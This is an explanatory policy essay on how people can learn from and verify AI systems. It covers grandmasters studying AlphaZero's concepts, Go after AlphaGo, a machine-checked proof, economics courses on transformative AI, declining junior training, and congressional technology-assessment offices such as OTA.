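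Courts have begun AI training and adopted AI tools before better evidence is available. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that New York's state court system now requires AI training for its entire workforce. It also cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 per cent said they used at least one AI tool and 30 per cent said they used AI for legal research. New York's court technology office certifies that the tools it approves are technologically safe, but not that they suit any particular task, so judges have to work that out for themselves. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a course on the specific tool will help them more than a general one.

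## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The officials and judges in those trials learned things their teachers already knew. A machine-designed system may use knowledge that no person has, so no person could teach it. Researchers have used chess to test whether experts can acquire such knowledge anyway.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to study, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, though nobody had put them there (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, first released in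 2023).

### Finding ideas that people lack

AlphaZero's network turns each position on the board into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, which gives a higher total when the concept is present than when it is absent. They had no examples of concepts that nobody knew, so they relied on the program's choices. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it rated lower, and searched for the simplest weights *v* that satisfied

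*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) stands for the network's numbers after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*t*) for its numbers after *t* moves of an inferior one. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality trivially, so that solution does not count. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

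Suppose the network produced only three numbers. The chosen line gives (5, 4, 7) and then (6, 1, 5), while the inferior line gives (3, 2, 8) and then (4, 4, 3). Only the first number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so the simplest solution puts all the weight on that number, and the candidate concept is whatever it represents.

Many candidates found this way are familiar ideas, or apply to a single position. The researchers removed them in three steps:

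1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so the disagreements pointed to things the program had learned late in its training.
2. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. It studied some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
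3. They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive the last two steps.

One surviving concept appears in a puzzle where the obvious move is to bring a bishop out to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the central square. This apparent waste of a move draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can now give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

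### The test with four grandmasters

The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, first solving four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

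| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games or took the second test without studying anything. When the student was a program, the researchers also trained it on random positions, and it improved much less. So the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answers in this experiment tended to be strange and patient moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but argue that players of this strength look for unobvious moves anyway. They could have tested it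 by giving each player some puzzles from another player's concepts. Equal improvement on those puzzles would have suggested that the players had learned a general lesson.

Luck probably contributed to the gains too. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, which often happens when first scores depend partly on luck. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply one of at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

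The grandmasters also had trouble saying what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. They could explain why a particular move was useful, but nobody had a name for the concept or a rule for when to apply it. One grandmaster called the idea behind a move "not natural". If the improvement was real, the players learned a skill from examples, and neither they nor their teachers could fully put that skill into words.

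### Human play in Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players, though it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, scored each move. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

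The quality of play in Go changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the superhuman programs, a move that departed from a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower, on average, than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

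The players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than simply memorizing the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, which is consistent with copying. But Shin and colleagues still found the improvement when they excluded the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. They also found it after the twentieth move, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had departed from the program's recommendations.

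These comparisons do not prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also describes research in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones, which may matter for agencies whose senior officials make the decisions.

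The change in style was smaller than it first appeared. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings emerged, whereas young professionals in the 1930s had invented many without computers. This is compatible with what Shin and colleagues found in the first 60 moves, since most of the new ideas may have come after the first two.

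### A proof that computers checked before people understood it

Mathematicians have recently received machine knowledge in a form that is much harder to understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too. At 40 lines to a page, the first version would fill 425,000 pages and the second 1,900.

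The day after the release, the organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs by applying basic rules of logic, so it can check an argument that it could never have found. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person must check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

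Alpöge chose the general approach, but he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports. The same article notes that, for most of history, mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing people and explaining the result were the same act. Lean can now check a proof without anyone having to follow its reasoning.

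Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted a rival 900-page proof without AI, and mathematicians were still working through it when Alpöge announced his result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They could follow Masullo's reasoning but did not yet know whether it was correct, unlike Alpöge's proof, which they knew was correct but could not yet explain.

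The checked proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and what else the method could prove. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said of Alpöge and Claude's work that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*), and compared it to strip-mining. Earlier in the year, he had argued that when people work slowly towards a proof, they also build expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

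Tao's verdict on the Riemann proof may be premature, since people have only begun to study it, and a version 200 times shorter gives them a better chance of understanding it. He has also suggested that AI could produce libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. Understanding would then come after the result, as it did with aspirin, but somebody would have to extract it. In an October lecture reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he warned that pursuing only solutions had become harmful to mathematics.

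Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that giving most people only the answers fails, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The same could happen to a minister who asks a program for the tax schedule that raises the most revenue. The program might answer correctly, but if the minister did not know that high earners can shift income between years, he or she would not think to ask for a schedule that discourages it.

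### What carries over to policy

Chess has fixed rules, quick feedback and an agreed measure of success. AlphaZero's moves could serve as an answer key because the program wins, but nobody has a comparable key for setting taxes or bank capital requirements.

A finance ministry could still try the method on the planner from the AI Economist. It could show officials simulated economies with the planner's tax rates and some worse ones, then ask them to choose rates for economies they had not seen. The officials might become good at predicting the planner's choices. But they would be learning about simulated workers who cannot emigrate or hide income, and an official who learned the planner's mistakes would score as well as one who learned what it got right. It would take years for the results of real reforms to reveal those mistakes. Real taxpayers also adapt to tax changes, whereas the rules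 of chess don't change as grandmasters learn.

The filtering is another obstacle. A chess player gains from any new idea, so the researchers could discard nearly all their candidate ideas, some of which were probably familiar or useless, without hurting the players. But a bank supervisor who learned only the most teachable parts of a lending program might miss the part that was about to fail.

Supervisors could more easily adopt the first filter, which looks for disagreements between versions. Suppose a developer updates a bank's credit model, and the old and new versions make different decisions on 300 of 10,000 applicants. A reviewer could study those 300 cases to see where the update matters, then try to predict the new model's decisions on other applicants. If she still could not predict them, the bank would know not to rely much on her approval. Even if she could, she would still have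 to find out whether the new decisions were better.

Verification without understanding also has some uses in policy. The FCC could trust its solver's channel plans because anyone with the interference data could check them. A ministry could ask for a machine-checked proof that, under a proposed tax schedule, earning an extra dollar never leaves a worker with less money. An official would have to understand that statement and decide whether it was the right promise to make, but she would not need to follow the proof. The proof would cover only the schedule's arithmetic, not how many hours people would choose to work under it.

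## Courses for economists and the supply of future experts

Deciding what a machine-checked proof about taxes should establish requires knowing economics. Most economists were trained to study economies in which people do the work. A few universities and charities now teach economists about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the economy roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

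### What the new courses teach

In August 2025, 48 people attended a two-week course described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Thirty-two were taking or about to start a PhD in economics, and 13 did research at universities or think tanks. Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, gave most of the lectures.

The first week was about economic growth. Students used task-based models, which treat production as a list of tasks, to study what happens as machines take over more of them. Suppose an economist needs ten hours to write a report, and AI learns to do five hours of that work instantly. She can now write two reports in ten hours, but improving the AI further at the same tasks would not let her write a third in that time. The second week covered the link between computing power and AI performance, then finance, inequality and the risk of human extinction.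 One of the 20 main lectures dealt with AI safety and another with governance.

The course trains people to build and question models of a whole economy. It would help a central bank economist work out whether interest rates should rise as machines take over research, but would be much less help to her in reviewing a bank's credit model. The students noticed part of this gap and asked for a session on AI itself, to match the opening weekend's review of economics. They also asked for more on how the effects of AI that researchers can measure today relate to the models. The lab did not run the course in summer 2026, but it has put the slides and recordings online.

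In early 2025, the British non-profit BlueDot Impact offered *Economics of Transformative AI*, a free online course aimed at working economists in universities, government and industry. It lasted nine weeks and took about five hours a week. Participants read and debated in groups of about six for five weeks, then each spent four weeks on a project. The units BlueDot now lists cover current AI systems, likely progress, automation, explosive growth and distribution. Participants needed no technical background and did not learn to program. The course cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant.

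Korinek teaches a free course too, described in GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*. Anyone with some background in social science can follow the first module, but the other five assume advanced economics. In Brynjolfsson's Stanford course, *The AI Awakening*, students build a working prototype of an AI product, which probably teaches them more about how such systems fail than studying a growth model would.

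None of these organizations appears to have tested what its students can do after the course. Stanford's students mostly said they would strongly recommend theirs, and the University of Virginia reports that 95 per cent of learners liked Korinek's. BlueDot points to graduates whose projects led to jobs at AI companies or influenced policy, but they might have managed that without the course. *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* describes a five-day version that BlueDot designed with 20 places. BlueDot could test its effect without much difficulty by choosing among suitable applicants by lottery and later asking all of them, including those not admitted, to find the assumption behind a misleading growth forecast.

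### The questions economists have set themselves

The courses can only teach what economists have worked out, and much of the subject still consists of open questions. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) grouped these questions into nine challenges: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength against other countries), information flows, safety, well-being and the transition. All three later helped organize "We Must Act Now".

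Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes a demanding threshold for transformative AI, under which total factor productivity would have to grow at least three to five times as fast as it has in the past. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more workers and machines cannot explain. If it is normally 1 per cent a year, output from the same inputs doubles in about 70 years, compared with about 18 years at 4 per cent.

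The Stanford and BlueDot courses concentrate on growth and distribution, where economists already have models. The parts of the agenda closest to an official's job get less time. These include how societies can prepare for crises such as mass unemployment or system failures, and how to reward companies for making AI safe. The agenda also covers how the role of human knowledge and skill will change, which affects whether there will be anyone to train.

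### Does training in economics mislead people about AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that studying economics can make people worse at thinking about future AI that could found companies, do research and learn new skills without supervision.

Byrnes objects first to the division of inputs into labour and capital. Economists usually class machines as capital, which people own and use to make their work more productive. The AI he has in mind would be a machine, but it would look for opportunities and act on them much as an entrepreneur does. Someone who pictures it as factory equipment may never ask what goals it would have, or who would win in a conflict. Byrnes adds that textbooks dwell on trade that benefits both sides, when whoever is strong enough can gain more by seizing things. He also thinks economists rely too heavily on gross domestic product (GDP), which can miss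 an enormous change if the new goods are cheap.

His most technical argument concerns prices. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* sets out two principles that economists have good evidence for. When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a product grows, manufacturers gain experience and the product gets cheaper. If an hour of AI work costs $20 and earns $30, firms buy more of it. The first principle implies that it keeps earning about $30, and the second implies that its cost falls, perhaps to $10, so firms want still more. Byrnes concludes that this market could never settle at a stable price, and that AI building more AI would produce explosive growth.

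Economists can answer that their growth models allow a market to balance supply and demand every day while the price falls and the quantity soars. Costs could also rise if chips or electricity ran short. Classing AI as capital does not always lead to a comforting forecast. Korinek classes it that way, and told the podcast Clearer Thinking that labour's share of income would shrink as AI replaced more workers. Pascual Restrepo used fairly standard tools to reach a starker result, in which growth no longer depends on human labour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commended him for defining artificial general intelligence in economic terms, which makes its effects easier to analyze rigorously.

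Other economists expect slow change because of "weak links", the five hours of the report that AI cannot yet do. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that AI will raise output by 4 per cent by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Byrnes's AI would have no weak links, since it could do everything a capable adult can. Much of the dispute is therefore about when, if ever, AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

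*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, partly tests whether economists have a blind spot about AI. It reports forecasts that 69 economists and 52 AI experts made between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 62 per cent. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all factory work. The median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050 under that scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent without assuming it.

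So these economists do take very capable AI seriously, but it is less clear whether they have thought through its consequences. Some gave reasons to do with AI itself, citing slow adoption and shortages of power and chips. Others doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it, which is the habit Byrnes complains about. But the economists were far from certain, and their range for 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

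Some economists agree with Byrnes about the categories. Jakub Growiec has proposed dividing production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, so that a brain and a computer belong to the same category. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* identifies another hidden assumption, that only people consume. If AI systems owned property and spent money on their own goals, welfare measures based on human satisfaction would no longer describe what the economy was producing.

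Byrnes has weaker support for his claim that the training is to blame. He relies on conversations with economists and examples of their writing, which cannot show what those economists would have thought if they had studied something else. He accepts that many non-economists dismiss such AI too. Still, the category matters in practice. A supervisor who regards a trading program as equipment will ask who owns it and whether it is reliable, while one who regards it as a trader will also ask what it is rewarded for and how it would respond to a new rule.

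### The missing junior loop

Even a perfect course might not produce enough people who can check AI, because much expertise comes from doing the job. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI removes the routine work that beginners learn from, and that this will eventually leave too few experts to check the AI. They call this the missing junior loop.

The argument starts from a difference between two costs. The cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing power and data grow, but the cost of having a person verify the result falls much less because it depends on human time. In the model, the cost of verification equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, divided by the expert's experience, so halving the experience doubles the cost.

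Experience, *S*, is a stock that people have to keep topping up. With simpler letters than the paper's, it changes over time by

δ × *E*^γ × (*W* + σ*P*)^(1 − γ) − *dS*

Here *E* is time spent on formal study, *W* on routine work and *P* on simulated practice. The fidelity of the simulations, σ, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The weight γ is high in fields that people can learn mostly from theory. The number δ sets how fast people learn, and *d* is the share of experience lost each year. Because study and practice are multiplied together, someone with plenty of one and hardly any of the other learns little.

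Suppose a trainee bank supervisor spends 10 hours a week studying and 30 on routine checks, and γ is 0.25. AI then takes over 24 of the 30 hours of checks. The table shows how fast she gains experience, before any losses, depending on how she uses those 24 hours.

| Use of the 24 hours | Speed of learning compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing that builds skill | 30% |
| More formal study | 41% |
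| Poor simulations (σ = 0.3) | 54% |
| Good simulations (σ = 0.8) | 88% |

Her employer has little reason to prevent this. Once AI does the routine checks more cheaply, giving them to a trainee costs money now, and another bank may benefit from her skill later. Agencies may also be slow to notice the damage. If an agency lost 5 per cent of its remaining experience each year and didn't replace it, about half would still be left after 14 years.

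Two other processes make the shortage worse. When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data for its successor. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses gains nothing, because a competitor will take the fee. Firms will also be tempted to have AI check AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. But two systems built the same way may miss the same errors, so the checks would give false confidence.

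Their remedy is for people to practise on realistic simulations, which AI itself could generate and tailor to each learner. They expect this to be far more efficient than traditional education or haphazard learning on the job. In the equation, however, σ cannot exceed 1, so an hour of simulated practice can never teach more than an hour of real work.

The model is theoretical, and the values in the example are invented. Catalini and colleagues assert that γ is well below 1 for many important tasks, but the equation doesn't show how far below. The model also doesn't count time spent verifying AI's work as a source of experience, so in the model a trainee who reviews AI decisions all day learns nothing from them. This assumption is easier to question. Professional Go players did learn from studying superhuman programs, although they were already experts and kept playing their own games.

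### Evidence on skills and hiring

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from Polish hospitals. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a comparison of 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths. After they began using the system in some examinations, the rate in those they did without it fell to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. Each period also lasted only three months, which seems very quick for doctors with thousands of examinations behind them to lose a skill. They may simply have become less watchful when the system was off.

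In a randomized trial reported in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those allowed to use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and were not significantly faster at the task. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a checker needs. Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Some asked it to explain things and scored about as well as those without it, while those who handed over the whole task did worst. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent to begin with.

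Both studies support the view that doing the work builds or maintains skill. But neither followed anyone for years, and the missing junior loop concerns effects over that length of time.

Junior hiring has fallen in some occupations. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had dropped by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. A year later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the gap had widened to 19 per cent, although there was still no widespread displacement of workers. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied some 285,000 US firms and found that those that adopted generative AI cut junior employment relative to the rest, mainly by hiring fewer people.

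AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies, which employ many of the young workers in exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Measures of exposure also conflict, and results depend on which one researchers use. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records up to 2024 and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their study covered workers of all ages, so it does not rule out harm to beginners.

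A fall in junior hiring also doesn't prove that there will be too few experts. A profession that used to train ten people for each one who became a senior expert could perhaps manage with five, if it chose them well and they still got enough practice. None of these studies looked specifically at bank supervisors or treasury economists, whose employers might hire differently.

### Four ways to keep people in practice

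The simplest remedy is for people to do some of the work without AI. Brunnermeier's slow trading venue would have this effect for traders. Evidence from aviation suggests that it matters which work people do themselves. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hands-on flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognizing when an instrument had failed. A supervisor may likewise remember how to calculate a capital ratio long after she has stopped noticing when a bank's figures look odd.

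Working without AI can also do harm, since a doctor who practises that way may miss a growth the AI would have found. A less risky approach is for a loan officer to write down her own decision before she sees the model's. She then has to think about every case, and the bank gets a record of where her decisions differ from the model's. This would save less time than showing her the model's decision first, so managers might drop the practice during busy periods.

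Simulated crises give people practice at handling rare events. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, staff rehearsed a birth emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the injury rate in such births fell from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent after the training began. The study compared the periods before and after training and was not a trial, but the difference is large. A central bank could rehearse a day on which most lending programs stop lending at the same time.

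However, people who rehearse a crisis may learn to handle only that crisis. In another simulator study by Casner and colleagues, published in 2013, 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies that arrived just as they had in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and less consistently. Anyone who writes a scenario about AI traders also has to guess how those traders would behave, and regulators did not foresee how the flash crash of 2010 would unfold. If an AI system writes the scenario, it may leave out failures that its training did not cover.

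An experiment in Turkish schools also shows a risk of practising with AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that offered hints prepared by teachers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. During practice, pupils whose chatbot offered hints did 127 per cent better than those without AI. In an exam without AI, these two groups did about the same, but pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI. The design of the chatbot with hints prevented the harm in this case but produced no lasting gain, so an agency should test its trainees after the simulation is switched off.

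Rotations put officials in a technical team for a few months. The US has a small program of this kind for cybersecurity, created by a 2022 law, which lets federal staff spend six months to a year at another agency. After half a year with the people who test AI models, a bank supervisor would know what the tests leave out and whom to call when a result looked wrong. This would strengthen collective understanding but not make her an expert, and what she learned about a particular model would soon be out of date. A placement with an AI company would also carry a risk of regulatory capture.

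Paid apprenticeships come closest to replacing the training that AI takes away, because beginners spend years working on real cases beside someone experienced. But AI also raises their cost more than that of any other remedy. In 2009, Regina Dionisius and colleagues found that Swiss firms on average made money while training apprentices, whereas German firms lost money. An important reason was that Swiss apprentices spent more of their time on productive work.

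Suppose an apprentice supervisor costs $80,000 a year and does routine checks that would otherwise cost the agency $60,000, so her training costs the agency a net $20,000. Once AI can do the same checks for $5,000, the net cost rises to $75,000. If she then leaves for a bank, the bank benefits from the training. Governments could share the cost through a levy like the one Britain has charged large employers since 2017 to fund apprenticeships. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good and to widen access to simulated practice.

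An apprentice would still need suitable work, such as assessing a sample of cases herself, comparing her conclusions with the AI system's, and discussing the differences with a senior colleague. Experienced supervisors will have less time for these discussions if each is also responsible for the work of more machines.

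## Technical expertise inside government: two public bodies

Few legislators or ministers will serve an apprenticeship in bank supervision or machine learning, so they need experts they can ask. Many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that sell it. Two governments have tried employing their own experts. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies and advise legislators, and closed it in 1995. The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 so that it could test AI models itself.

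### How OTA advised Congress

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they were voting on large scientific programmes without advice of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the body that Congress eventually created in response.

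A board of twelve legislators governed OTA, six from each chamber, split equally between the two parties. The board appointed the director and could dismiss them. Only the board, the director and the chairs of congressional committees could start a study. Even so, OTA received many more requests than it could handle, according to Graves and Schuman (2020) in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

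If OTA still existed, a committee chair could ask it whether banks should let AI agents approve loans. Its staff would define the question, hire contractors to supply missing expertise, and consult bankers, borrowers' groups and computer scientists. Outside experts would review the draft. The final report might run to hundreds of pages and compare the likely effects of several options, such as a ban, a limit on loan size, or stricter liability for the banks. It would not recommend one, because choosing between cheaper loans and fewer unfair refusals is a political decision. OTA's assessments took 18 months on average.

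OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, short background papers and workshop proceedings. In its last years it had a budget of about $22 million and around 140 permanent staff. It could demand information from any executive agency, and its board could issue subpoenas. But Congress had forbidden it to run laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's measurements.

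### A paper on missile defence

OTA's most contested publication was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, to write a background paper on using lasers and similar weapons in space. In April 1984 he concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for public expectations or national policy.

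Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information. It particularly criticised work that OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to examine Carter's paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

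Carter's technical judgement has held up well. In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take ten years or more of research to find out whether such weapons could be effective. The government ended the programme in 1993 without putting a laser weapon in space. But Carter had measured the technology against the nearly perfect shield that Reagan had promised. Someone who thought an imperfect shield was worth having could accept all his physics and still support the programme. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's methods, argued that its studies sometimes presented value judgements of this kind as objective.

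It is hard to tell how much the paper influenced Congress, which kept funding the programme but usually gave it less than the president requested. The resentment persisted, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted".

### Why Congress closed OTA

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA tried to help sooner through briefings, testimony and informal conversations. But its critics were inconsistent. Early ones complained that it produced too many short analyses, and later ones that it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected committees' immediate needs.

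A parliament's technology assessment office can work quickly. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Germany's parliament kept its own office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched.

The complaint about bias had a structural cause as well as a political one. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives from OTA's creation until 1995, so every House committee chair who could request a study was a Democrat. The evenly divided board gave Republicans a say in how OTA worked, but probably couldn't offset the majority's advantage in choosing what OTA studied.

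In 1994, Republicans won control of Congress after promising to cut waste. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted Congress to abolish one of its own agencies before asking for deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA accounted for less than 1 per cent of the legislative budget and mainly served committees, so it had few defenders. Graves and Schuman think the symbolic value of abolishing it mattered far more than missile defence or suspicions of bias. A Heritage Foundation witness who argued for abolishing OTA in 1995 told Congress that it did "good work and useful work".

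Some members of both parties tried to save OTA's work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service, but the Librarian of Congress, who oversees that service, opposed the plan. Congress ended OTA's funding in November 1995 but did not repeal the law that created it, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

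### The office inside the Government Accountability Office

Those who wanted to close OTA argued that other agencies could do its work, including Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then created a science and technology office, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the office was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

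It also depends on the budget of its parent agency, GAO. CSRL's *OTA*, the web page of a campaign to bring OTA back, reports that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a proposal to cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent.

Two draft bills from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, would give Congress more technical help with biotechnology and other technologies. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science and technology office into law for ten years. Any member of Congress, not just committee chairs, could ask the office for help, and it could hire AI specialists outside the usual civil service rules.

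The draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology would authorize $13.4 million a year but not appropriate it, although the commission's summary says it would. Congress would still have to vote the money, which is what it stopped doing for OTA. Divided among 100 staff, the sum comes to $134,000 each for pay and all other costs, which would make it hard to hire AI engineers unless GAO added money from its general budget. OTA's last full budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars, and Graves has estimated that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

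The second draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The adviser's office would educate members on request, help committees recruit experts and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology company leaders. The briefings could teach members a good deal, but they would also give the companies regular access to the people who regulate them.

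The adviser would have less protection than OTA's director. Either chamber could remove the adviser by passing a resolution, so a party with a bare majority in one chamber could do it alone. Neither party had a majority on OTA's board.

In July 2026, the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the Tech FUTURES Act. Both texts are proposals from the commission and would have to pass Congress to become law.

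### Borrowed technologists

Fellowships offer Congress a quicker way to get expertise. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of senators and representatives, and the Horizon Fellowship also places them in federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship that trains conservative staff in AI policy. A fellow can read a company's account of its safety tests and suggest questions for a hearing the same day, which OTA could seldom have done. But each fellow works for one office for a limited time, and the office may lose much of what she has learned when she leaves.

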